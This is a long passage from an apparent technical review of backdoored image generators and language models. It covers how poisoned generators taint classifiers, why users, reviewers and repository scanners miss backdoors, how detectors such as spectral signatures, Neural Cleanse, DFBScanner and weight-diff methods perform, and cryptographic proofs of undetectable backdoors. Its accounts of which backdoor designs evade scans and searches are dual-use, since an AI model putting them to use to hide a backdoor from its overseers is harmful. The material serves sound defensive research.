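If a viewer who never misses a trigger finds none in 300 images, the upper limit on the share of poisoned images is 1%. For a viewer who catches 61.4% of poisoned images, the limit is about 1.6%. If the trigger is as hard to see as Xiang and colleagues', the viewer's chance of catching a poisoned image is close to zero, and even a large sample sets no useful limit.

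A clean sample can therefore rule out some attacks almost completely. If a user requests 20 images labelled 1, a generator that replaces half of its 1s with triggered zeros has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing only ordinary 1s. This conclusion applies only to the classes the user sampled and the version of the weights file that generated them. A thousand clean ships from Lu and colleagues' generator, for example, would be no evidence that its airplanes are clean.

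How much a clean sample should reassure the user that the generator has no backdoor of any kind depends on how often attackers choose triggers a person could see. Suppose a user thinks there is a 1% chance that a generator is poisoned, and that half of all attackers would choose a visible trigger. If the user looks at enough images to catch 95% of the visible triggers and finds nothing, the chance that the generator is poisoned falls to about 0.53%. Looking at ten thousand more images could lower it only to about 0.50%, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from triggers the user would not see.

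## Why users rarely look, and what a warning changes

Looking at a few dozen of a generator's images is often enough to expose a visible trigger. Rance and colleagues expect that users usually won't look, because the images will probably go straight into training and users won't inspect them unless they already suspect a backdoor. Their argument isn't based on a survey or on observing users. It depends on how people run generators, why they use ones that strangers trained, and what their ordinary tests show.

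### Images that nobody saves

Augmentation code commonly works as a wrapper around the dataset, an arrangement that Rance and colleagues call the most popular in machine-learning frameworks. When the training program requests an image, the wrapper loads one, alters it and passes it on. The altered copy is held only in memory and discarded after use. A small generator such as a DAGAN can run in the same way. Rance and colleagues trained their MNIST classifiers for 300 passes through the data. A user who generated a new image for each of the 60,000 training images on every pass would produce 18 million images, none of them saved for later inspection.

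So a user is unlikely to see the images by accident, but can easily check them on purpose by adding a few lines of code to save the first hundred. Users of diffusion models may not need the extra code. Because these models take many steps to make each image, people have a reason to generate a set once, store it and reuse it, and anyone who opens the folder will see the images.

People also look at generated images for reasons unrelated to security. Someone trying a generator for the first time will probably open a few images to check their quality. With the 2022 generator at p = 0.5, five images labelled 1 would usually include a zero. The argument leaves out this kind of casual check, and nobody seems to know how common it is.

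### Why people use generators that strangers trained

Briglia and colleagues write that developers rarely train large image and text models from scratch, because this takes massive datasets and a lot of computing equipment, so they download trained models instead. Training Lu and colleagues' 200-class diffusion model from scratch would have taken one graphics card more than 16 days. Fine-tuning takes much less computing, but a user who fine-tunes still starts from somebody else's weights.

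Cost is a weaker explanation for a small generator like the 2022 one. Its images were tiny, and Rance and colleagues worked on a machine with four gaming graphics cards. People may download such a generator because it's convenient.

Users depend on other people's weights because training is expensive, but opening a few images takes only minutes, so users who don't look must also trust what they download. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes how people pick a network from a leaderboard or a recent paper, find a copy online, sometimes from an unofficial source, and seldom verify it. Harmless copies often differ from the original in small ways, so a difference doesn't look alarming. A familiar name isn't a guarantee either, because the paper mentions attacks on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, in which attackers re-registered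 names that had belonged to other models.

Some software asks for permission before it runs a stranger's code, but people soon ignore a warning that also appears for harmless models. On Hugging Face, users who load a model that includes its own code must switch on an option to trust that code. Briglia and colleagues point out that well-known models from Microsoft and Salesforce require the same option, so users learn little about the risk from it. A poisoned generator with a standard design needs no unusual code, so its users wouldn't see even this warning.

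### Tests that give no reason to look

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes backdoored models as behaving normally under almost all conditions. Users judge an image generator mainly by the accuracy of the classifier they train with its images.

The 2022 generator would have done badly on that test, because accuracy on MNIST fell to 83% at best. A user who wanted to know why might well have opened some of the images, which is the inspection that Rance and colleagues considered unlikely. Lu and colleagues' generator raised accuracy above the level reached without augmentation, which gives the user no reason to look. Rance and colleagues' argument therefore fits this later attack better than the one they were writing about.

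Tampering can also slow a network down. Eleven of the twelve types of backdoor that Langford and colleagues built into network architectures increased running time by 3.5% to 8%. Few people would notice this without timing an untampered copy for comparison. Altered weights usually don't cause even that much delay, because the network does the same multiplications whatever values the weights have.

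### What reviewers notice without a warning

The nearest direct evidence about unsuspecting users comes from code review. In July 2026, Briglia and colleagues reported a test with 14 machine-learning practitioners: ten PhD students, one master's student and three people from industry. Each reviewed two files that define the model Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about pictures, and two that define BLIP, which matches pictures with text. Only one file in each pair had a backdoor, which took up about 1% to 1.5% of the file. They had 15 minutes to choose the version they preferred in each pair and say why. Nobody told them that a file might contain a backdoor.

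Eight participants preferred the backdoored version of Qwen3-VL, and ten preferred the backdoored version of BLIP. Their reasons included coding style, how the file imported other code, and what looked like extra features. The overall 18-to-10 preference for the backdoored versions means little, because 28 coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven almost one time in five.

More importantly, none of the 14 raised a security concern, even though they didn't have to find the relevant files among the many in a real software package. They took the added lines for ordinary code.

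Briglia and colleagues modelled their test on an earlier one by Langford and colleagues, who recruited 11 people from one university's computer science department. Five were undergraduates, five were PhD candidates and one was a graduate, although Childress and colleagues call them professional reviewers in their survey. Participants looked at pairs of network definitions, for a minute each, and said which they preferred. They chose the backdoored network in 12 of the 36 comparisons that included one.

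The two networks in a pair had different designs, such as AlexNet and ResNet, and people chose between them mainly by simplicity, coding style and what they already knew. The low share therefore doesn't mean that they sensed something wrong. People rarely remarked on the backdoor's code, and when they did, they usually ignored it as a part of the network they didn't really understand.

### What changes after a warning

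Briglia and colleagues then told their participants that the files might contain a backdoor, described in general terms how it would behave, and gave them five more minutes. Each of the 14 participants had two backdoors to find. One person found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, and nobody found the one in BLIP. Several participants instead marked harmless code as suspicious, including standard operations and parts they didn't recognise.

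Five minutes is very little time to check four files, but the participants had a clean version of each, and a program that lists the differences between two files would have narrowed the search considerably. Briglia and colleagues don't report whether anyone tried this. A user who downloads a single file has nothing to compare it with.

In the second half of Langford and colleagues' study, participants knew that the networks might contain backdoors and had two minutes to examine each one. The main result was that they identified the backdoor 37% of the time. This matches the detailed results, which list 11 finds in 30 reviews of backdoored networks, but the text mentions 10 finds in 55 cases, including 25 reviews of networks that had no backdoor. Participants weren't confident about half of the backdoors they identified.

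Reviewers found some backdoors much more often than others. Four of the five people who reviewed EfficientNetV2 found its backdoor, compared with one of the eight who reviewed GoogLeNet. In SwinTransformer, the code editor displayed a warning about unusual characters in the backdoor's code, but five of the six reviewers still missed the backdoor.

Participants also raised false alarms in 10 of the 25 reviews of clean networks. Suppose that one file in a hundred has a backdoor and that reviewers do as well as these did. Out of 1,000 files, they would find about four of the ten backdoors and flag nearly 400 clean files, which somebody would then have to check.

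Participants most often suspected a routine passage that downloads trained weights from a website. Langford and colleagues count this as a mistake because the passage had no backdoor, but they add that the weights it downloads could have one. Someone reviewing the code of a poisoned generator would be right to worry about the equivalent line, but studying it more closely wouldn't show whether the weights contain a backdoor.

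The next most commonly suspected passage rescales images using unexplained numbers. Such numbers are normal in machine-learning code, and Langford and colleagues expect people to keep dismissing warnings about them while that is true. They also cite a 2023 study by Mink and colleagues, whose title begins "Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy", as evidence that people in machine learning lack security awareness.

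In January 2024, Langford and colleagues gave the six backdoored files to two chatbots, using three different prompts. With each prompt, Google's Bard found two or three of the six backdoors, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 found at most one. Bard found 8 in 18 attempts (44%), slightly better than the participants' 37%, so the study's conclusion that language models outperform people holds only for Bard. Both models also mentioned harmless components.

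These chatbots are long out of date, and current models would probably do much better. But even a perfect reader of code would miss a backdoor that exists only in a generator's weights.

### How far the code studies apply to images

Both studies were small, relied mostly on students and gave people little time. Langford and colleagues, who call their results anecdotal, also had participants talk to an interviewer as they worked, which may have influenced them. Briglia and colleagues call their results qualitative. The studies used different backdoors, files and time limits, so it's hard to tell why one group found 11 of 30 and the other found 1 of 28. In both, hardly anyone thought about backdoors until the researchers mentioned them, and most of the searches that followed failed.

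Warnings may help more with images than with code. People need no training to tell a zero from a one, and the participants whom Nguyen and Tran had told what to look for caught nearly all the striped traffic signs. But Xiang and colleagues had also told their participants about triggers, and those participants did no better than chance when the trigger was fainter.

A warning also seems to help more when it is specific. Jang and colleagues' participants rarely flagged blended-in logos when asked whether anyone had manipulated the picture, but they found the logo when they had a copy of it. The user of a generator would probably get only a general warning, since anyone who could describe the trigger would already have found the backdoor.

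None of these experiments observed people using a generator for their own work. To test Rance and colleagues' argument directly, researchers could give practitioners a generator and an ordinary training task, and record how many opened the images.

### What model repositories scan for

A warning could come from the website that hosts the generator. Hugging Face had 3,273,389 public model repositories on November 26, 2026, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), so programs have to do most of the checking. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that the site scans every file for malware whenever somebody uploads a change.

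Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* lists two other kinds of scan, one for passwords and access keys in uploaded files and one for harmful code in *pickle* files. Pickle is a format for saving data from Python programs, including a network's weights, and opening a pickle file can run code hidden in it. Cisco has announced that it will provide the malware scanning, using an updated version of the ClamAV scanner.

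Outside companies also scan the site. According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, by April 1, 2025, a scanner called Guardian had checked 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. These totals are now 20 months old, although The Next Web (2026) was still quoting them in May.

These figures are not counts of backdoors, or even of attacks, because Protect AI treats any file that can run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever its author intended. JFrog, another security company whose results appear on Hugging Face, designed its scanner to raise fewer false alarms, because code inside a weights file isn't always malicious, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes. Two scanners can therefore disagree about the same file. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* says that Hugging Face may mark a model as dangerous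 when JFrog's scanner doesn't, or vice versa.

These scans would be very unlikely to notice altered weights in a standard architecture. Protect AI added four detectors in the six months to April 2025. One checks for archives that can write to the user's disk when a model loads, two check for code that runs when somebody loads or uses a model, and one checks for architectural backdoors. All four concern code, file handling or network structure. JFrog's documentation likewise lists the file types it scans for malicious code.

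A poisoned generator needs no malicious code or extra structure. Its file can have the right number of weights in the right arrangement, and each weight can look ordinary. In the earlier one-pixel program, for example, the values that whitened the pixel were valid numbers. A scanner could recognise a poisoned file already on a list of known malicious models, but somebody would have to discover the backdoor first.

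Hugging Face gives a file that passes its malware scan an "ok" badge. Some users may take the badge to mean that the model itself is safe, and so look at its output less carefully, though this is a guess.

Scanners can also miss ordinary malware. In November 2026, the security site malspark checked all of Hugging Face's public model repositories and found five malicious language models, with 2,428 downloads between them. Two of the model files had Windows spyware appended after the weights. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus and pickle scanners had flagged neither. malspark has published a tool that checks for such additions and rebuilds a clean file with identical weights. This removes appended malware, but it would not remove a poisoned generator's backdoor, which is in the weights themselves.

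## Searching outputs and weights by machine

Scanners on model-sharing sites check files for malicious code, but a program can also search for the backdoor itself. It can generate a million images, examine what a classifier has learned from them, or compare two sets of weights. The results depend heavily on whether the generator produces tainted images in normal use or only when it receives a special input.

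### Generators that wait for a special input

Rawat and colleagues built generators that produce a hidden image only when they receive one specific list of random numbers. In their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the image was a devil's face, but they were worried about hidden images that are offensive or illegal. A company that learned of such an image might have to scrap everything it had built with the generator, because it couldn't prove that the image had never appeared.

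In principle, anyone who samples such a generator for long enough will see an abnormal image. A standard neural network is *continuous*, meaning it makes almost identical images from two inputs that are close enough together. Suppose every normal image differs from the devil's face by at least some fixed distance. All the inputs in a small region around the special one give images within that distance of the devil's face, so none of them is normal. The random inputs come from a bell curve, which gives every such region a probability above zero.

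That probability can still be far too small to matter. In an invented example from Rawat and colleagues, the generator takes 128 random numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative, and produces stray images whenever all 128 are positive. The probability of this is 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 in 10³⁹. At a billion images a second, the first stray image would take about 10²² years to appear, on average. The example is generous because it assumes a region much larger than the immediate surroundings of one input.

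Rawat and colleagues tried two kinds of search on real generators. In one, they drew a million random images and measured how close the nearest came to the devil's face. In the other, they used optimisation to look for the input z that makes this distance as small as possible:

‖ G(z) − x ‖²

Here G(z) is the generated image, x is the devil's face, and the distance is the sum of the squared differences between their pixels. The search starts from a random input z, calculates a small change to z that would bring the image closer to x, makes that change and repeats. Training works the same way, but changes the weights instead of the input.

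The researchers tested four attacks. TrAIL and BAAAN train a generator from scratch, and BAAAN had been designed by other researchers. ReD retrains an existing generator, and ReX adds units to an existing generator and trains only those units.

| Generator | MNIST: nearest of a million | MNIST: optimisation | CIFAR-10: nearest of a million | CIFAR-10: optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1820.4 | 820.64 | 1078.2 | 263.19 |
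| BAAAN | 1824.3 | 0.0814 | 337.3 | 0.2179 |
| TrAIL | 882.0 | 0.0983 | 857.1 | 0.5112 |
| ReD | 1814.1 | 0.0021 | 1069.1 | 0.0024 |
| ReX | 1814.1 | 815.51 | 1078.2 | 362.50 |

Searching a million random images revealed almost nothing. For most of the attacks, the image nearest the devil's face was about as far from it as the nearest image from a clean generator. In three cases it was closer, but no closer than an image that optimisation could produce from a clean generator, so it can't have looked much like the face.

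A search by optimisation found the hidden image in every generator except those made with ReX. Each figure is the worst result over several special inputs, so the search found the devil's face hidden by ReD every time. With ReX, it missed at least one special input on each dataset. Rawat and colleagues suspect that the added units leave the search with almost no gradient. A modified search worked better, but it required knowing which units the attacker had added. The ordinary search succeeded against ReX on a much smaller generator, which had 195,000 weights compared with over 2.3 million in the others.

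ReX was easier to find in the weights. The added units and the original ones run side by side through the middle of the network without affecting each other, which leaves large blocks of zeros in the tables of weights. Rawat and colleagues could detect these blocks in their small generators. But when they used ReX to hide a stop sign in StyleGAN, a large generator of human faces, the weights in the altered layer looked normal. A defender might notice that the network had grown by about 18%, but the right size for a generator is hard to judge because legitimate designs for the same images can differ tenfold in size.

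A defender needs a lot of information for these searches. Optimisation and looking for blocks of zeros both require the weights. Someone who can only request images from an online service might miss even a crude attack in which a switch selects between two complete generators, though anyone who opened the model would see it. The distances in the table also come from searches in which the defender already had a copy of the devil's face. Without one, a defender could search for any image unlike the training data, but would have to decide how different an image must be to count as suspicious.

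### Odd groups in the training set

A generator that poisons classifiers, by contrast, produces tainted images in normal use, so a program can easily collect some. Recognising them without a copy of the trigger is harder. Two well-known methods, *activation clustering* and *spectral signatures*, do this by checking whether the images with one label fall into two groups.

For both methods, the user trains a classifier on the suspect images and records the numbers in its last hidden layer for each one. These numbers, the image's *features*, summarise what the network has found in the picture. Activation clustering sorts the images of each class into groups with similar features. In a poisoned class, one group may contain images that the network recognises by the object, and another those it recognises by the trigger. The spectral method finds the direction v in which the features of a class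 vary most and gives each image the score

( v · (f(x) − m) )²

where f(x) stands for the image's features and m for the average over the class. The user then discards the images with the highest scores.

This works best when triggered images are a small part of the class. Suppose that along v all the clean images sit at one point and all the triggered ones at another, a distance of 1 away. If a tenth of the class is triggered, the average lies 0.1 from the clean images and 0.9 from the triggered ones, so clean images score 0.01 and triggered ones score 0.81. If half of the class is triggered, every image scores 0.25, and the scores can't distinguish the two groups.

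In the CIFAR-10 test by Lu and colleagues, half of the airplanes were real photographs without the trigger and half were generated images that were supposed to have it, so the spectral scores might fail. Activation clustering might split the airplanes into the right two groups, but this would be weak evidence of a backdoor, because a clean generator's images might also differ from photographs. A much sharper split among the airplanes than in the other classes would be more suspicious. If the user examined only the generated images, every airplane would have the trigger and there might be no second group.

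Activation clustering and spectral signatures both need the poisoned training set, as Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. A generator's user can provide it only by saving the generated images, which augmentation code often discards. Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) write in *From Detection to Correction* that activation clustering is too complex to use easily in practice and that spectral signatures detect subtle backdoors poorly.

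Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, look for two other signs of poisoning. One is a label that doesn't match the image. They use CLIP, the network that matches pictures with captions, to estimate the probability p that the label is right, and score the image as

−log p

An image scores about 0.1 if its label has a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. This check should catch the zeros that the 2022 generator produces when triggered, if CLIP recognizes handwritten digits well enough. It would miss a striped airplane labeled "airplane".

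The other sign is that the classifier learns an image unusually quickly. A trigger is an easy and reliable clue to the class, so the classifier is already very confident about triggered images after five passes through the data. Xu and colleagues calculate the same score with the suspect classifier's own probabilities and treat the images with the lowest scores as suspicious. They then train the classifier further to retain what it learned from the clean-looking images and unlearn what it learned from the suspicious ones.

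On CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned, the method reduced the average success rate of eleven attacks from 97.2% to 0.2% and raised average clean accuracy from 91.7% to 93.2%. For SIG's stripes, the attack success rate fell from 93.9% to 0.0%. Only one of the eight other defences compared got SIG's success rate below 10%, and it lowered clean accuracy by more than five points. For the attack by Jha and colleagues, which changes only labels, the success rate fell from 99.2% to 0.5%.

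These attacks put triggers on real images, so the results may not carry over to a generator. Clean generated images might be easier to learn than photographs, which would make many of them look suspicious. The eleven attacks also didn't include Narcissus or COMBAT, whose fine patterns a generator tends to blur. Because the method ranks images against each other, it always marks some as suspicious, even in a clean dataset. It can repair a classifier, but that doesn't establish whether the generator was poisoned.

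### Testing the finished classifier

A user can also test the classifier rather than the images. Lu and colleagues tried two widely used methods, Neural Cleanse and Fine-Pruning, on classifiers trained with images from their poisoned version of Stable Diffusion.

For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that would make the classifier assign any image to that class. A backdoor provides a shortcut to its target class, so the change needed for that class should be unusually small, such as nine pixels when the other nine classes each need about 100. The program then calculates an anomaly index for each class, which measures how far the size of its change is from the typical size, and flags the classifier if any index is above 2.

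Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor with each of the two triggers that Lu and colleagues tested, SIG and U-COMBAT, probably because both triggers cover the whole image and the method works best on small patches. Its anomaly index was even lower for U-COMBAT than for the original COMBAT attack.

Fine-Pruning removes the neurons that are least active on clean images, because they may serve only the backdoor. Lu and colleagues removed more and more of these neurons but never achieved high clean accuracy and a low attack success rate at the same time. The backdoor may share its neurons with ordinary recognition, in which case removing them harms both.

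Both methods date from before 2020. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, present a newer one, DFBScanner, which examines only the classifier's last layer. This layer gives each class i the score wᵢ · f(x) + bᵢ, where wᵢ is a list of weights and bᵢ is a single number called the bias, and the class with the highest score wins. If the trigger changes the features by δ, an image of class j goes to the target class t when

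(wₜ − wⱼ) · f(x) + (wₜ − wⱼ) · δ + (bₜ − bⱼ) > 0

The first term is usually negative because the picture really shows class j. The other two have to outweigh it, so training tends to leave an anomaly in the target class's weights or bias. The anomaly differs between networks. In one that Yu and colleagues examined, the target's weights were no larger than those of other classes, but its bias was the largest. DFBScanner therefore combines several measurements and compares the result with the pattern in clean classifiers.

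Yu and colleagues tested the method on more than 5,000 backdoored classifiers with 12 kinds of architecture, 20 kinds of trigger and four datasets. It caught 97.17% of them and wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean ones, while no competing method caught more than about 64%. It takes about a millisecond per classifier and needs no images, while Neural Cleanse can take more than eight days on a network with 250 classes.

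Even so, if 100 of 10,000 classifiers had backdoors, DFBScanner would catch about 97 of them and also flag about 94 clean ones.

DFBScanner can't examine a generator, which has no classification layer, but it could examine the classifier that the user trained. It might work there, since a classifier trains on triggered images the same way whether a generator made them or a person edited photographs. But the backdoors that passed through Lu and colleagues' version of Stable Diffusion often failed even when the trigger was present, and weaker backdoors may be harder to detect. If DFBScanner did detect one, the user still wouldn't know whether it came from the generator or from some other part of the training data.

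### Detectors for diffusion models

*Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for diffusion models whose weights the examiner isn't allowed to see. The company running the model instead provides the noise predictions the model makes while generating each picture. With an ordinary prompt, the predictions at neighbouring steps are similar. A trigger in the prompt diverts the model from the picture it would normally make, so the predictions change abruptly at some steps.

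The detector calculates the average squared difference Dₜ between the predictions at step t and the step next to it. From 500 clean samples it learns the usual value μₜ and the usual spread σₜ, and it raises an alarm if at any of the steps it monitors

Dₜ > μₜ + kₜ · σₜ

The number kₜ varies between 2.5 and 6. It is higher at steps where the predictions are usually steady, to prevent false alarms.

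On Stable Diffusion v1.4, the detector judged 86.1% of prompts correctly, averaged over five attacks. The best competing method, which also needs access to the model's internals, reached 75.1%, and a method that uses only the finished images reached 64.5%. The detector's accuracy ranged from 96.2% on an attack that produces nearly the same picture every time to 74.4% on one that replaces a single object. On the larger model SDXL, it averaged 78.5% over four attacks. The clean samples that serve as its baseline must also be generated with the same settings as the images being tested. When Wang and colleagues changed how strongly the prompt steers the picture but kept the old baseline, the detector did much worse.

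These figures measure how well the detector recognises triggered prompts. Lu and colleagues' generator has no triggered prompts, because an ordinary request for the target class is enough to produce images containing the trigger. A user could compare the noise predictions for "golf ball" with those for other classes, but may find no abrupt change, because the generator learned to produce golf balls with the trigger in them and need not switch from a normal picture partway through.

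Scanning the prompts would fail for the same reason, and it is unreliable even when a prompt contains a trigger. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) reports tests of four text scanners on prompts for a different family of generators. One scanner caught 70% of triggers that swapped a letter for a look-alike character, but only 4% to 6% of those that inserted a word.

### Comparing weights with those of other models

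If a generator is a fine-tuned version of a public model, a defender can subtract the public model's weights from the generator's and see exactly what fine-tuning changed. But it is hard to tell a malicious change from the many benign ones. Recent work on this problem has mostly concerned language models, and the three studies below tested only language models.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tried to read the trigger phrase from the difference without running the suspect model. The method measures how strongly the changed weights respond to each *token*, the words and pieces of words that a language model works with. This measurement alone is nearly useless. Two harmless fine-tuned models with the same base ranked the tokens in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.78, so most of the ranking reflects the base. Khilar therefore also measured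 several clean fine-tuned models and calculated how unusual each token's score was by comparison:

(score in the suspect model − average score in the clean models) / spread among the clean models

In one example, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:" and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Across two small models, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The method needs the base model and about five clean fine-tuned models. It recovered nothing from two groups of models, 24 in all, that Khilar had trained to defeat it.

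Weight-based detectors may also work less well on larger models. Khilar cites earlier work in which one such detector separated clean from poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights but scored only 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5.

Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for the hidden behaviour as well as the trigger. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to behave differently in response to certain triggers, for instance by working a particular topic into its answers. They translated the main directions of change in the weights into ranked lists of words. Their best method put a word that named the backdoor among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings. They describe this as a way to compare methods, not a detector, because they knew which word to look for and a real examiner wouldn't.

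They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger just as high in these controls. A word can therefore stand out just because it appeared often in training, so an examiner still has to check whether it changes the model's behaviour.

False alarms were a greater problem for the scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026), which combined weight comparison with several other tests. It labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious". The "backdoored" label was always right in this small test, but no model passed, so the scanner couldn't have been used to identify a model as safe.

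Some of this could carry over to image generators. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned one generator from Stable Diffusion, which is public, so a defender could calculate the difference between the two sets of weights. They trained their CIFAR-10 generator from scratch, so it has no base to subtract. A defender would also need a different way to interpret the change. With a language model, the trigger can appear near the top of a list of tokens, but no such list exists for stripes or a faint pattern of pixels.

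Clean models for comparison would be fairly quick to make, since Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion in about an hour. But a user with the images and equipment to make five clean generators could use one of those instead. The approach makes more sense for a website or an auditor that examines many versions of the same base model.

### Checking every image with a vision-language model

A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, could check far more images than most people would have the patience for. It could also check every image during training, before the program discards it. This would remove the risk that a small sample contains no poisoned images, but it would help only if the model detected the trigger.

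Wahida and colleagues used five vision-language models to look for poisoned photographs in face-recognition data. The triggers were realistic items such as make-up, hats and glasses, and the labels were correct. Each model examined every photograph, and a majority vote decided whether it was poisoned. Wahida and colleagues report 100% accuracy in detecting and correcting poisoned images across three datasets. This is encouraging, because people could easily overlook these triggers as ordinary parts of a photograph. But the triggers were all things a model can describe in words, and the photographs didn't come from a poisoned generator.

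Voting helps only if the individual models are already fairly good. If each model catches a poisoned image with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five catches it with probability

10a³(1 − a)² + 5a⁴(1 − a) + a⁵

If five models independently check for a pattern and each has an 80% chance of detecting it, a majority will detect it 94% of the time. If each has only a 10% chance, that falls to less than 1%. Independence is a strong assumption, because a faint pattern that one model can't detect will probably go undetected by the other four too.

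Some evidence suggests that faint or small changes escape detection. *Token by Token, Compromised* gives an example in which an attacker edited training images to plant an anarchy symbol. CLIP rated the edited images and the originals as almost equally similar to the words "anarchy symbol", even though those words named what the attacker had planted. CLIP is much simpler than current vision-language models, so this doesn't show that a current model would fail. But many vision-language models first convert the picture into a summary of its content, and a pattern that changes each pixel by only a few brightness steps may be lost in that conversion.

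A checker that is too weak to judge single images could still expose a poisoned class if the user counted how many images it flagged in each class. Lu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 training set contained 5,000 generated images of each class. If a model flagged 1% of clean images and 3% of triggered ones, it would miss nearly all the triggered airplanes. But it would flag about 150 airplanes and only about 50 images from each of the other classes, a difference far too large to be chance, so the user would know which class to examine. Jang and colleagues' test of GPT-4o also suggests that checking images in groups helps, since the model detected a repeated logo more easily when it was given several pictures together.

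Current models are much better at reading images than GPT-4o, but neither Jang and colleagues nor Wahida and colleagues tested the output of a generator that poisons classifiers. A current model that can write and run programs might not need to see the trigger. For each class, it could compare the average generated image with the average real one, which should reveal fixed stripes.

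## Proofs of undetectability, and safeguards that do not need detection

A future detector might catch a backdoor that every known detector misses. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, used cryptography to rule out future detectors as well. In their example, a bank pays a contractor to train a classifier for loan applications. The contractor could plant a backdoor and then sell customers tiny changes to their applications, such as a slightly different loan amount, that guarantee approval. Testing the classifier on old applications would reveal nothing wrong.

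### What "undetectable" means in the theorems

Suppose an examiner receives a model that is either clean or backdoored, and runs a program A that answers 1 for "backdoored" and 0 for "clean". The program's *advantage* is

advantage = | Pr[A(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[A(clean model) = 1] |

A program that flags every model has an advantage of 0, and one that is always right has an advantage of 1. Clean and backdoored models are *computationally indistinguishable* if no efficient program has more than a negligible advantage. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a measure of the problem's size. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1 over any fixed power of n.

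The models may still differ, and a program with unlimited time might find the difference. Similarly, an encrypted message isn't random, but it looks random to anyone who lacks the key and has only a realistic amount of computing time.

In these theorems, a backdoor comes with a secret key that lets its holder change an input slightly so that the model gives a different answer. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if the definition holds for programs that can only query the model, and white-box undetectable if it holds for programs that also receive every weight. Both versions compare the backdoored model with models from a specified honest training method.

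### What the theorems cover

The black-box theorem covers classifiers trained by any method and assumes only that *one-way functions*, functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Most of cryptography makes the same assumption. The trigger is a *digital signature*, a string of bits that only the holder of a private key can produce but that anyone can check with the matching public key. Without the private key, no efficient program can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original give different answers. Collecting other people's triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. But an examiner who inspects the model's internals may be able to detect the backdoor.

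The white-box theorem covers far fewer models. Its main case is *random Fourier features*, a network with one hidden layer of fixed random weights and a trained final layer. The theorem assumes that even quantum computers cannot efficiently solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The attacker runs the honest training program on honest data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient program can recognise the backdoor, even with all the weights and the training data. However, anyone who sees one input both before and after the attacker alters it can work out the key and use it on other inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a white-box result for another simple network with random weights.

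They prove that some backdoors are undetectable, but when the examiner has the weights, the proof covers only these simple networks. Their conclusion that under standard assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is broader than this, since a backdoor planted in another way could still be easy to find.

Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) extended the white-box guarantee to neural networks trained by any method, provided that the publisher then obfuscates them (*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*). Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how. The theorem requires a very strong form of obfuscation, and the clean models in the comparison must be obfuscated too. Publishers don't normally obfuscate image generators in this way, so an obfuscated one would probably attract attention.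 Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes such constructions as still far from practical. The 2026 paper also presents a different backdoor that no program could detect from the weights, however long it ran.

### Two tests in 2026

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the random-feature backdoor with ordinary scientific software. The backdoored model was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. The real key changed 86.9% of the backdoored model's answers, while a random fake key changed 48.9%, about chance. With a different parameter setting, the real key worked at least 99.8% of the time. None of six statistical tests distinguished the backdoored model from a clean one.

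This is good evidence that someone with ordinary programming skills could build the backdoor, but weak evidence about whether an examiner could detect it. Collins and colleagues ran the same tests on pairs of clean models and again found no difference. That rules out frequent false alarms but doesn't show that the tests could have caught a real backdoor. They also point out that their models, which take at most 128 input numbers, may be too small for the hardness assumption to be meaningful. Even a small image such as an MNIST digit, at 28 by 28 pixels, has 784 input numbers.

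In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) backdoor pre-trained image classifiers of the kinds people use in practice. They prove that no efficient program can reliably tell their backdoored classifier from a copy of the original with random noise added to some of its weights. The noisy copy gives almost the same answers as the original, so flagging it would be a false alarm. The proof assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern confined to a few unknown coordinates of otherwise random data. It covers only classifiers that end in fully connected layers, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer.

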